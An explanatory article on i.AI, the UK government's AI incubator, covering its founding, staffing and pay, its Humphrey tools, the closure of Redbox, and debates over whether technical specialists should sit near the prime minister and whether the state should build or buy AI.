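# i.AI in UK debates over government technical capacity on AI

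## What i.AI is and what government technical capacity means

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, usually written i.AI, is a team inside the UK government that builds AI software for public services. It has about 60 staff, mainly engineers, along with designers, product managers and some civil service strategists. Most of them came from outside the civil service, according to i.AI's *About us* page. Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, set the team up in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the team and moved it to another department.

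i.AI's sixty people are a tiny part of a civil service of around half a million, but it gets attention because it bears on a long-running question in British administration about how much technical expertise the government needs on its own payroll and how much it can leave to suppliers. This expertise is usually called technical capacity, meaning the government's own ability to build, judge, buy and run technology. Foreign governments also have an interest in the answer. *How to build an AI team in government* (Wani, 2026) calls i.AI "one example of success" and summarises a draft playbook, which Wani co-wrote, for countries that want to copy it.

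### Why the government created it

Dowden's case was mostly about productivity. He told a government training conference that using AI for routine public-sector tasks could be worth billions, and conceded that the public sector had not been quick to adopt new technology, as ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team* reported. His examples were correspondence, call handling, health care and welfare. One of the team's first jobs would be to find out which government systems held data in good enough order for AI to use. Dowden called the team a "hit squad", a phrase Fudzilla was still using in *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025).

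The argument had shifted a little by the March 2024 Budget, when the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised to more than double the team so that the government would have in-house expertise, according to DOF Online's *Reaction*. The California Department of Technology's *The United Kingdom is Building AI for the Public Good* (2026) reports a third account, which Liam Wilkinson, i.AI's head of AI incubation, gave to Californian officials in November 2025. He said that public bodies have to do more with less and have little room to experiment, and that i.AI exists to bring in strong technical people and let them try things.

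These reasons imply different tests of success. If the point is to save money, i.AI has failed unless it produces savings. But it could be worth its cost as a way to keep expertise inside the state, even if half its tools failed.

The government asked Laura Gilbert to set up i.AI. Gilbert was a former particle physicist who had worked in defence intelligence and quantitative finance, then helped run a medical technology start-up, before joining 10 Downing Street in September 2020 as its first director of data science. i.AI grew out of the data team there, 10DS. The fullest first-hand account of how i.AI began is Gilbert's testimony to MPs in March 2025, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Gilbert was describing a team she had founded and still had a stake in the debate, having left government that January to run an AI-for-government programme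 for the Ellison Institute of Technology and the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a policy institute that campaigns for more AI in the state.

### Staff, money and pay

i.AI began with 30 technical experts. In February 2024 Dowden announced 40 more, as Bew (2024) recounts in *Welcome to the i.AI*, the team's first blog post. Filling those posts has taken a long time. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported a minister's figure of 43 staff that September, against an agreed 70. The following June there were 46. In September 2026 the team's home page, the Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI*, gave the number as "60+".

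i.AI spent £5 million of its £12 million budget for the year to March 2025, including £3.7 million on salaries, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Fudzilla. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), i.AI's parent at the time, attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment". But it also said, of reports that i.AI was struggling to hire, "We don't recognise these claims", which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Selection, security vetting and pay are likelier bottlenecks than a shortage of applicants, since recent vacancies had reportedly drawn nearly 250 applications.

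i.AI pays well by civil service standards and modestly by those of the AI industry. Its average salary in 2024–25 was £67,300, when the civil service median was £35,680. Engineers earn more than that average. The Incubator for AI's 2026 *Applied AI Engineer* advert gives a range of £85,000 to £145,000 for most offers. The civil service's ordinary pay scales do not go that high, so i.AI adds a "technical allowance" to a normal base salary. At the top grade the base is £71,525 and the allowance is £73,475, so more than half of the salary is outside the standard scale. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. For someone on £145,000 it comes to about £20,700, which is still good but is only 14 per cent of the full salary.

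Gilbert did not think the state had to match industry pay, telling the committee that people will accept less for work that matters to them if the offer is within about 30 per cent of what they could earn elsewhere and they "do not feel stupid for taking the job". That may be true for much of the technology sector, but it cannot be true for the leading AI companies. Fudzilla put starting pay for OpenAI's software engineers at about $238,000, which is more than i.AI's top rate.

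### How i.AI hires

Gilbert was most critical of how the civil service chooses technical staff. It relies on behaviour-based interviews, in which candidates describe how they handled past situations. Gilbert complained that a candidate whose CV is full of the right jargon can pass without anyone checking whether they can write software. Under Gilbert, i.AI set a four-hour coding test. Candidates received some data, a connection to an outside service and a problem, and had to build a working application however they liked. The assessors then read the code and asked why the candidate had chosen one model over another. The 2026 process still tests candidates directly, with a take-home test, an interview to discuss it and two further interviews.

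Engineers now join on fixed 24-month contracts. This fits what Gilbert called a "tour of duty", in which they come in for two years, fix something and go back to industry. Gilbert had found it very hard for a technologist to rise in the civil service without becoming a manager of policy teams, so short stays were partly a response to the lack of a career path. Meta funded a smaller route in by giving $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, for 12-month fellowships at i.AI, as Horton (2025) reported in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*.

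A drawback of short contracts is that the person who built a tool may be gone when it needs repair. i.AI treats departures as a selling point and lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places its alumni have gone. Its tools have also relied on those companies' models.

### The Humphrey tools and the models inside them

In January 2025 the government grouped five tools for civil servants under the name Humphrey, after the wily official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* describes the launch. The five were:

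- Consult, which sorts the public's written answers to government consultations into themes.
- Parlex, which searches and analyses debates, parliamentary questions and committee hearings.
- Lex, which finds and explains relevant legislation and court cases.
- Minute, which transcribes meetings and drafts summaries of them.
- Redbox, a general chat assistant for drafting and summarising documents, which i.AI retired in 2025.

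i.AI also works outside Whitehall. Its Extract tool turns old planning documents into digital map data for local councils, and Caddy supports advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt, benefits and housing problems.

All five Humphrey tools are applications that depend on large language models, systems that have learned from enormous quantities of text to produce text, and outside companies made these models. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the non-profit Fairly Trained, found out which models the tools used through a freedom of information request. According to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025), Consult, Lex and Parlex used OpenAI's GPT models, while Redbox offered GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The government's transparency records from spring 2025 agree on the two tools they cover. The Incubator for AI's *Building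 better government* page explains that civil servants can now connect Lex to an AI assistant they already have, such as Microsoft's Copilot. In that case, i.AI no longer chooses the model.

i.AI's engineers deliberately built fairly little on top of the model for Redbox. In DSIT's *Redbox* record, the team says it built "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models because detailed built-in instructions had produced confusing answers in unusual cases. The useful work was in providing secure hosting, so that officials could upload sensitive documents, and in setting up one large account with the suppliers to replace scattered departmental ones. The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT, and civil servants had no approved alternative for material that sensitive.

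Consult involved more engineering. DSIT's *Consult* record sets out a chain of separate requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. The software expands the consultation question with background, so that it makes sense on its own.
2. The model marks each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. The software groups the responses by that label and sends them in batches, and the model lists the themes it finds in each batch.
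4. The model merges duplicate themes into one shorter list.
5. It rewrites the themes in neutral wording, so that a theme does not itself take a side.
6. It goes back to every response, assigns the themes that apply and gives a reason.

Civil servants then check the results and can change them. i.AI wrote the instructions, the batching and the checks on output format, but did not train GPT-4o further.

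### Four kinds of technical capacity

People who argue about technical capacity often mean different things by it. It helps to distinguish four abilities, because a government can have one without the others, and i.AI supplies much more of some than of others.

**Judging technology** means being able to tell whether a product does what its seller promises on the government's intended task. i.AI does this for its own projects. Before settling on GPT-4o for Consult, the team tried BERTopic, an older method of finding topics in text, and rejected it partly because users struggled to understand the topics it produced. It then compared Consult's answers with those of policy advisers. More recently, it has recruited 146 teachers to help build tests for AI tutors, work that could help the state judge other people's products as well as its own.

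Witnesses disagree about how scarce this ability is elsewhere in government. Gilbert told the committee that before the 2024 reorganisation DSIT had 2,200 staff, of whom 100 claimed any technical skill, and that many people in senior digital posts were not technologists Gilbert would hire. Richard Pope, the first product manager of the GOV.UK website, told the same session that every sizeable department now has very good digital people. They may both be right, because Pope was talking about practitioners, including designers and researchers, while Gilbert was talking mostly about engineers and their managers.

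**Buying technology** takes technical judgement and the commercial skill to set requirements, negotiate a price and keep the freedom to change supplier later. A buyer with enough in-house expertise to judge what suppliers offer is known as an intelligent customer. i.AI plays a small part in this. It held the central account for Redbox's models, and its *Head of Applied AI Engineering* advert lists experience of "build / buy / partner decisions" as desirable but not essential. Commercial teams elsewhere do most public purchasing, and a witness told a House of Commons committee that these teams are "often stretched pretty thin".

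**Building applications** means turning an existing model into a tool that an official or a council can use. This is i.AI's purpose, and nearly everything it has published is an example.

**Training frontier models** means creating the most capable general-purpose systems from scratch, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. i.AI does not do this and could not on a budget of £12 million. Its engineers may train or adapt smaller models for a particular job, which costs much less. A state that relied on i.AI alone would still depend on foreign companies for frontier models, the main component of its AI systems.

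The AI Security Institute is a separate body that was set up to test advanced models for safety and does not build public services. The government launched it in the same month as i.AI under the name AI Safety Institute, as *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced.

### Where i.AI has sat, and what people dispute

i.AI changed its place in government twice in its first 14 months:

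- **November 2023:** i.AI starts work in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government, and reports to 10 Downing Street.
- **8 July 2024:** four days after the general election, DSIT announces that it will take in i.AI, along with the government's main digital teams.
- **January 2025:** i.AI becomes part of an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS), still within DSIT, as the GOV.UK page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* records.

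The government then broke up DSIT itself in July 2026.

Each move took i.AI a step further from Downing Street. That matters to anyone who thinks technical specialists should sit close to the prime minister, which is the first of three disputed claims. Its best-known advocate is Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Boris Johnson in 2019 and 2020. The second claim, which TBI has argued for, is that the state should build AI tools itself even when it could buy them. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, takes a more mixed line. It recommends that the government use a consistent framework to decide whether to build in-house, buy or run an innovation challenge, and that it use its purchasing power to shape the market. The third claim is that AI in government will save very large sums. Ministers quote £45 billion a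 year, but this is an estimate for digitising public services as a whole, and i.AI's tools could account for only part of it.

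## Should outside specialists sit close to the prime minister?

Dominic Cummings argued for putting specialists at the top of government years before he had the power to do it. In 2014, after three years as a special adviser (a minister's political appointee) at the Department for Education, he wrote a long attack on Whitehall, as people call the UK's central departments. He went on to direct Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit, and was Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020. His argument has three premises:

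1. Generalist officials lack technical skills that the government needs and that are scarce everywhere.
2. The civil service's normal recruitment and pay will not bring in people who have those skills.
3. Specialists who do get in will change decisions only if the prime minister backs them.

Most of his critics accept much of the first premise. They object more to his way of hiring, and most of all to the idea that a team around the prime minister can fix the rest of government.

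### Missing expertise

In January 2020 Cummings used his blog to advertise for data scientists, software developers, economists, project managers and "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. He wrote that he had to make decisions far outside his competence and that the prime minister and other ministers lacked the expert support they needed, as Civil Service World's *Cummings seeks "weirdos and misfits" to work in No.10* reported. In 2014 he had blamed education, complaining that the degree in politics, philosophy and economics that many future politicians and officials take rewards fluent talk and teaches nothing about running a complex project. He cited a survey in which only 40 per cent of 100 MPs could give the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin.

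Sam Freedman, who worked with Cummings as a policy adviser at the Department for Education, agrees with much of this. He writes in *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state* that Whitehall moves its high-flying generalists around too often and keeps technical specialists out of decisions. But Lord Fulton's report on the civil service made similar complaints in 1968. If governments have known about the problem for half a century, something other than ignorance must explain why it persists.

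Freedman thinks the arrangement suits politicians. Ministers typically stay in a post for about two years, and only one in ten of the junior ministers appointed in 2010 lasted the full parliament. Ministers with so little time want quick results and have little interest in slow, expert-led policy. The coin-toss survey fits Freedman's explanation rather well, since it tested MPs, not officials.

Freedman also accuses Cummings of inconsistency for wanting a scientific approach to government while also wanting the policies he favoured put into effect at maximum speed. He says that no policy he or Cummings worked on at the department had a proper evaluation, such as a randomised trial, because ministers introduced them nationally without a pilot. His remedy would start by requiring ministers to pilot any non-emergency policy, and get an independent evaluation of it, before extending it to the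 whole country.

Specialists also need usable data. In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, Lloyd wrote that much of the data departments held in 2020 was poor in quality, hard to share or stuck in old IT systems. A small team in Downing Street could clean up the figures that reached the prime minister, but Lloyd called this "a drop in the information ocean".

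Even when the centre of government has the right knowledge, it may not act on it. In October 2020 the national Covid contact-tracing service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it was using Excel spreadsheets. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) that someone had explicitly warned Downing Street about the spreadsheets months earlier.

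### Hiring people who do not fit

Cummings wanted "true cognitive diversity" and thought the civil service's personnel system would keep it out. In a passage of the job advert reproduced by Personnel Today, he wrote that the government should learn to use unusual people "without asking them to conform to the horrors of 'Human Resources'". He complained that managers at the Department for Education could not give good officials a pay rise to stay in important jobs, and that they had to interview staff the department had already marked for removal before they could fill a vacancy. He also claimed that in three years he did not come across anyone who had lost their job for incompetence.

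The government had been looking for scientists and engineers for years, with moderate success, so it was already partly receptive to Cummings's ideas, according to Prospect's *A Silicon Valley-style disruptor?* His own results were mixed at best. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to 17 technology contractors, former government employees and members of Cummings's team, and concluded that the "weirdos and misfits" advert had produced only two hires, both of whom Downing Street quickly dropped because of their views. The post of government chief digital officer, first advertised in September 2019, was still empty when Cummings left. Several technical leaders and entrepreneurs said they had turned down requests to work on government digital projects, some because they did not want to help deliver Brexit.

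This last point is awkward for Cummings because his argument assumes that a determined leader can recruit specialists whatever their politics. A post close to a divisive prime minister will put some of them off, and some will work for a public service but not in a political office. NHSX, a health technology unit founded before Cummings reached Downing Street, attracted a strong technical team. During the pandemic it devised a system for sending scarce ventilators where they were most needed.

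Cummings also recruited beyond the blog advert. According to Guido Fawkes' *No 10 to beef up Cummings's data unit* (2021), in July 2020 he sought someone to set up 10DS, a data unit in Downing Street, at £135,000 a year. The unit was to have data engineers, data scientists, an in-depth analysis group and a "skunkworks", a small group that builds experimental things outside an organisation's usual procedures. By February 2021, after Cummings had left, it was advertising two more posts, for which it could apparently relax the usual security requirement of five years' residence in the UK.

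Cummings seems to have been right that the standard rules make it harder to hire specialists. i.AI came to a similar view and adopted a coding test and a technical allowance on top of normal pay. But i.AI has kept special terms since leaving the Cabinet Office, so a team does not have to be near the prime minister to get them.

### What a prime minister's backing can do

Cummings's case depends most on his premise about the prime minister's backing, which is also the hardest to test. At the Department for Education he had found that nobody could change the personnel rules without David Cameron, then prime minister, who was not interested. By 2025 he had extended this into an argument that technology plans fail because officials agree to them, delay them and wait for the minister to leave. He therefore thinks the government cannot take AI seriously unless the prime minister also controls senior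 appointments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. He would close the Cabinet Office and put a stronger 10DS in the prime minister's own office. It would have live access to any data the prime minister needs, including the Treasury's, and would check every figure the prime minister receives.

Dominic Cummings cites what happened to his own recruits as evidence. He says nearly all the talented outsiders he brought in during 2020 left within months of his departure, and he thinks the rest had gone by 2022. By his account, the prime minister had abandoned the plan and senior officials were keeping the recruits out of meetings. Laura Gilbert, however, arrived two months before Cummings left and stayed in government for more than four years.

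Even when specialists had ready access to the prime minister, Downing Street did not always get its way. Johnson asked for a feed of detailed NHS performance data. Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS, is said to have resisted, asking what use the prime minister would have for it, and Downing Street received a simplified version. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Cummings was also unable to get NHSX's engineers onto the contact-tracing project.

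Ben Warner, a data scientist from the Vote Leave campaign whom Cummings had brought into Downing Street, faced a similar obstacle. During the first lockdown, his team used emergency purchasing rules to get survey data on public behaviour. Warner recalls in *Permission to go*, a 2026 interview with Government Transformation, that someone had blocked that route by the second and third lockdowns.

Cummings answers that Johnson never really backed him, which may well be true. But if every failure counts as proof that the prime minister did not try hard enough, no failure can count against the theory.

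Other critics doubt that the approach would work even with a committed prime minister. The data specialist Jeni Tennison noticed that the January 2020 advert had no roles for coordinating departments or helping them to change. Tennison (2020) thought it looked like a plan for an insular team that would have brilliant ideas at the centre and then impose them. Lloyd had a related worry about 10DS, whose job advert promised "challenge and feedback" to departments, because people take criticism better from someone in their own group and relations between Johnson's Downing Street and the departments were already bad. Lloyd also found it unnerving that the information pack for candidates did not discuss data ethics.

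Freedman focuses on who delivers public services. Over five decades, governments have weakened local councils and handed much of this work to large contractors. He argues that brilliant project managers in Downing Street are of limited value if an outsourcing company such as Capita is doing the actual project management.

Whether specialists need to sit close to the prime minister probably depends on their work. A prime minister deciding whether to lock down the country needs someone in the room who understands the epidemiological model and can say how far to trust it. But a tool that digitises planning documents is useful only if local councils adopt it, and working from Downing Street seems unlikely to help with that.

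### From 10DS to i.AI

Warner founded 10DS in 2020 to give the prime minister the best available evidence and, in his words, to "make Downing Street a more intelligent customer around technology, data and analytics". Of the four kinds of technical capacity, this mostly involves judging technology, with some help on buying it, whereas i.AI mainly builds applications.

When Cummings left, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street's data revolution?* (2020) found it unclear how much of his programme would last. 10DS survived, and Gilbert ran it before founding i.AI. Redbox, i.AI's first open-source AI project, came out of a hackathon (a short event at which people build prototypes) that 10DS hosted. According to Bew, a civil servant who attended came up with the idea, so one of i.AI's best-known early tools started with an insider. i.AI also had a forerunner in the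 Cabinet Office, which from 2022 had a small software team with the same initials, the Incubator for Automation and Innovation.

Cummings is connected to i.AI through people and ideas, but he does not appear to have endorsed it or said anything about it in public. Given his wider argument, he might well think it too weak, since it has no power over appointments, budgets or other departments' data.

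The No10 Innovation Fellowship also began while Warner was in Downing Street, as a pilot of around eight people. Warner says its fellows acted as trusted translators who could discuss hard technical problems with civil servants in full detail and had the confidence of the prime minister's office. On his account, the fellowship mainly gives people a mandate. Government Transformation quotes him as saying that it puts great people in and gives them a title that tells everyone "you have permission to go".

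Warner concludes from this that the government too often looks outside "rather than backing our own people to be great". He does not want another delivery unit, or another process for checking on processes. Warner and Cummings agree that capable people need authority, but Warner is much more hopeful about finding them in the existing civil service. He has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company, Electric Twin, simulates public opinion with AI and would like to sell to government.

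Labour figures have taken up parts of the diagnosis. Cummings claims that the Cabinet Office repeatedly tried to shut down 10DS, and that some officials and Morgan McSweeney, Keir Starmer's senior aide, saved it in 2024, but this account rests on his word alone. The government's interest in the Vaccine Taskforce, the pandemic unit that obtained Britain's Covid vaccines, is firmer evidence of Labour's partial agreement. Darren Jones, as chief secretary to the prime minister, wanted to spread the taskforce's model across government but left the post before he could do so. The next prime minister used the same model for AI.

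### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, soon after he succeeded Starmer. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out where DSIT's work went. It does not mention i.AI, so i.AI's place in the table comes from the Institute for Government.

| Work that DSIT used to do | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
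| GDS, which includes i.AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, and put a new AI Taskforce inside it. The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads efforts to get the public sector to use AI. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and reports directly to the prime minister. The rest of the taskforce reports to the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet.

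The official reasoning is close to Cummings's third premise. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the Vaccine Taskforce showed the value of "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister". Cummings would presumably object to the role of the cabinet secretary, whose job he wants to reduce to running a small secretariat.

Two senior appointments to the unit followed. In August Ollie Ilott became the director general in charge of it, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). In September Jade Leung became its security adviser, a post the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

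Warner would have gone further in moving technology to the centre of government. Interviewed before the changes became public, he said that moving GDS from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024 had been a mistake, because technology should not sit in "a small department with no levers of power". Burnham agreed with him about AI strategy but moved GDS to the culture department, which is unlikely to be what Warner wanted.

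The Institute for Government thinks the mistake was breaking up DSIT. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop concedes that the department had been slow to gain influence over others and had struggled at first to absorb the digital teams. But the worst of these problems were over, and DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's own digital strategy. The work is now spread over three departments with wider briefs. Restructuring on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, partly for new IT and for bringing different departments' salaries into line. Dunlop also points out that GDS had struggled to carry out digital transformation when it was in the Cabinet Office, where Warner thinks it should have stayed.

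Warner and Dunlop both think that a technology team needs political support, but they differ on whether it has to be near the prime minister to get it. Dunlop argues that if DSIT was too weak, Burnham could have given it the backing it lacked. GDS's history slightly supports Dunlop's view, since it has now had difficulties both near the prime minister and further away. But GDS is only one organisation, and its circumstances changed in many other ways between the two. The AI Taskforce will be a better test, but it is less than five months old, which is too young to judge by results.

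i.AI has ended up on the far side of the split. In July Dunlop placed it inside GDS, and so in the culture department, while the minister for AI works across two departments that do not include GDS. The AI Taskforce is responsible for spreading AI through the public sector, but i.AI is outside its chain of command. If the AI Taskforce wants i.AI to build something, it will presumably have to reach an agreement with another department. Neither the fact sheet nor the AI Taskforce's launch announcement mentions i.AI or describes any formal link between the two teams, so the government may still move it to the centre.

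## Should the state build its own AI tools or buy them?

About six weeks before the July 2024 general election, TBI and Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients, jointly proposed moving i.AI into Downing Street. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) recommended merging i.AI with the Central Digital and Data Office, a Cabinet Office unit, to form an "AI Mission Control" whose chief executive would report regularly to the prime minister. The chief secretary to the Treasury would take charge of digital transformation and AI, and the Treasury would tell departments to include AI proposals in their funding bids.

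Macon-Cooney and colleagues say little about i.AI. They use its figures on how long it takes to analyse a public consultation, and otherwise treat it as one of several scattered AI teams that needed a single leader.

They were also less committed to building in-house than TBI's general support for state capacity might suggest. They thought the government would need thousands of small AI tools, most costing no more than a few million pounds. Departments could make some of these themselves, but most would benefit from private AI firms' help. They thought it uneconomic for governments to train large language models for most purposes. The main exception was a national security model, which they thought might cost up to £50 million to create and £5 million a year to maintain. To staff this work, they would have paid AI specialists at least 75 per cent of the private-sector rate, at a cost of about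 £110 million a year, roughly nine times i.AI's entire budget for 2024–25.

The Labour government merged the two teams in January 2025, but put them in the new GDS, inside DSIT. The AI Taskforce of July 2026 is much closer to Mission Control, though i.AI is not part of it.

### Scan, pilot, scale

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025), which Matt Clifford wrote for the new government, makes 50 recommendations. Sixteen of them (31 to 46) concern the government's own use of AI, and most of these are part of a method he called "scan, pilot, scale".

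In the scanning stage, officials match what AI can do to problems worth solving. Each of the government's five "missions" (its main policy goals) gets an AI lead who looks for them. A central technical team follows the market, and officials meet suppliers' product teams to learn what is coming and explain what the public sector needs.

A pilot starts with a choice between building the tool, buying it and running an innovation challenge, in which outsiders compete to solve a stated problem. Engineers then make a prototype, or officials buy one through a quick, simple process. The prototype is evaluated and the results are published.

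Scaling means spreading successful pilots beyond the organisations that ran them, nationally if possible. Clifford wanted a central service with its own budget to do this. He also wanted common standards and reusable, open-source code, so that a tool made for one public body could run in another.

| Stage | Recommendations on in-house teams | Recommendations on procurement | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
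| Scan | 32: a technical team to track AI and its uses | 33: partnerships with suppliers and start-ups | |
| Pilot | 35: rapid prototyping; 36: hiring AI specialists; 37: a place to experiment with data and models | 38: faster purchasing, with more checks as spending grows | 34: a framework for choosing to build, buy or run a challenge |
| Scale | | 40: national tenders | 41: shared technology for running AI models |
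| Throughout | | 43: using the government's weight as a customer to shape the market | |

Clifford favours buying once a tool leaves the pilot stage. Under his approach, in-house engineers do most of their work before that, in scanning and prototyping. One of his core principles is to "invest in becoming a great customer". He wanted tenders to encourage new companies, start-ups to be paid for each competition round they get through, and contracts to require suppliers to keep adopting newer technology. Part of his reasoning is industrial policy, since a government contract can help a British AI company grow in a way that a tool built by i.AI mostly cannot.

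The government agreed to all 16 recommendations on the day it published the plan. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) promised to build on i.AI's hiring, its experimentation environment and possibly its technology. It also named Caddy, i.AI's tool for Citizens Advice, as an example of the pilots it would scale up first. But for the recommendations on the scaling service, faster purchasing and national tenders, DSIT promised only to "scope" the work or the options.

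DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) counts 38 of the 50 actions as met. That count calls for caution because DSIT was assessing its own work against its own commitments, and because scoping a service is much easier than running one.

The review reported some results from building tools in government. Minute, which transcribes meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 councils, and DSIT expected to offer Extract to every council by spring 2026. But on the general question of whether to build or buy, DSIT had sided with Clifford. Its new AI Commercial Strategy "prioritises buying from the market", and i.AI had also become the single point of contact for companies with AI to sell.

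The government has been slower to publish detailed rules for choosing. DSIT had promised Clifford's build-or-buy framework for summer 2025. A wider Digital Sourcing Strategy, also meant to explain when to build and when to buy, was due in March 2026, but DSIT paused it to concentrate on renegotiating large technology contracts, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

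### Building in order to buy better

The government may have reason to build some of its AI even if it buys most of it. Engineers who have built a tool know which parts of the job are hard, so they can write a sensible specification and spot exaggerated claims in a sales pitch. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, has told departments to strengthen their "intelligent client function" and work out their key requirements before they invite bids, as Sanchez-Graells recounts in *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons*.

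Planning is the best example so far. In November 2025 DSIT invited companies to bid for a tool to help planners decide applications, aiming to halve the time the simplest ones take. techUK's *Procurement opportunity* (2025) described the project as an extension of i.AI's work on Extract. AI tutoring has a similar division of labour. According to the UK government's *Quarterly report January–March 2026* (2026), i.AI and the Department for Education are developing benchmarks and helping to design the tutors, while companies are invited to help build them.

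These cases show that building and buying can go together, but not that the engineers had to build something first. The AI Security Institute has become good at judging advanced models without running any public services. The audit office also complained about contracts that departments had awarded with too little preparation, and one team of about 60 people cannot prepare everyone else's contracts. The argument works best for a small group of builders closely involved in particular purchases.

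Advocates also say that a central team saves departments from each building the same thing. Redbox partly supports this. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the Department for Business and Trade used i.AI's code, joint workshops and seconded staff to get its own version running in a month in 2024. Over the next two years, though, the department changed the tool so much that it became a different product. It renamed its version "Assist", then "DBT Assist" because other parts of government already had a GCS Assist and a Survey Assist.

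So i.AI has not stopped departments from duplicating each other's work. Sharing code clearly helped the trade department start quickly, but that is a benefit of sharing rather than of building in-house, and a single central contract with a supplier could also avoid duplication.

### What an engineer costs

The most concrete argument for building is that the government's own engineers cost less than consultants. Wani makes this argument in a summary of the draft playbook on i.AI, which the International Growth Centre, an economics research organisation, put online in September 2026. Wani is not neutral, having co-written the playbook with i.AI's Liam Wilkinson and three others.

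Wani estimates that an i.AI engineer on a salary of £105,000 to £115,000 costs £163,000 to £178,000 a year, after adding an employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent and then 20 per cent of the total for overheads. A consultant from one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, at £900 to £1,400 a day, costs £198,000 to £308,000 for a working year of 220 days. On these figures, employing the engineer instead saves between £20,000 and £145,000 a year.

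But the government can stop paying a consultant when the work runs out, while an engineer on the payroll costs the same whether busy or idle. To find the point where the two cost the same, divide the engineer's annual cost by the consultant's daily rate:

| Days of work a year at which costs are equal | Consultant at £900 a day | Consultant at £1,400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer costing £163,000 | 181 | 116 |
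| Engineer costing £178,000 | 198 | 127 |

Employing an engineer is cheaper than hiring consultants only if the government needs enough days of work. If the consultants charge rates at the top of their range, the engineer has to be needed for a little over half of a 220-day year, which a busy team should manage easily. At the lowest rates, the figure can be 90 per cent of the year, which leaves very little room for a project that turns out to be useless.

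Wani probably overstates the engineer's cost slightly, by applying the pension contribution to total pay when i.AI pays it only on base salary. Even with i.AI's highest base salary, £71,525, the engineer would cost about £151,000 to £163,000, and the break-even range would fall to between 108 and 181 days. But the estimate doesn't separately include the cost of replacing people whose contracts last only two years, and it assumes that a day of an engineer's time is worth the same as a day of a consultant's.

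Wani also argues that in-house staff carry what they learn from one project to the next, which is hard to price but may matter more than the daily rate. This benefit depends on staff staying for more than one project.

A bigger limitation is that the government has an alternative to both consultants and in-house engineers. For a common task such as summarising documents, it can buy a product that a company has already developed for millions of other customers. This can cost less than having in-house engineers build a chatbot, even when they are much cheaper than consultants.

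### What happened to Redbox

By early 2025 Redbox had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and DSIT. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* judged i.AI's tools more effective than the free version of ChatGPT, but that was a weak benchmark. DSIT was already evaluating Redbox alongside a stronger rival, Microsoft's Copilot, which works inside the office software that many civil servants use.

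In October 2025 the Incubator for AI published its lessons from building and shutting down Redbox, and it retired the code that December. The following spring Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told MPs that DSIT had closed Redbox, Parlex, Caddy and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. Caddy closed about 16 months after it had been a model for national expansion. Murray said several of the tools were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to Global Government Forum. He also wanted to move the engineers to harder problems in areas such as social housing and education.

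Redbox gave officials a secure assistant before the alternatives were ready, and its code gave the trade department a head start on a tool that is still in use, so it would be too harsh to call it a waste. Continuing to pay for it would have been a mistake, though. Its history suggests that the government should avoid building general-purpose assistants, since companies with far more engineers will keep improving theirs.

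i.AI seems to have drawn that lesson, and has kept Extract and Consult, which do narrower jobs. The trade department reached a similar view from the other direction. Instead of a blank chat window, DBT Assist now offers specific tools, including one that checks the argument and evidence in advice to ministers and another that finds information about companies in internal databases. Dennen and Chernbumroong, who are describing their own department's product, argue that the most valuable government tools are not the most general ones. Their tool has so far outlived both Redbox and the department that made it, which is now part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

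Replacing Redbox with a commercial product did not reduce the government's reliance on foreign AI companies. Even an early version of Redbox ran on one of their models, as NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* records. A British application built on an American model is only partly British, as critics say, but the same is true of most AI products the government could buy.

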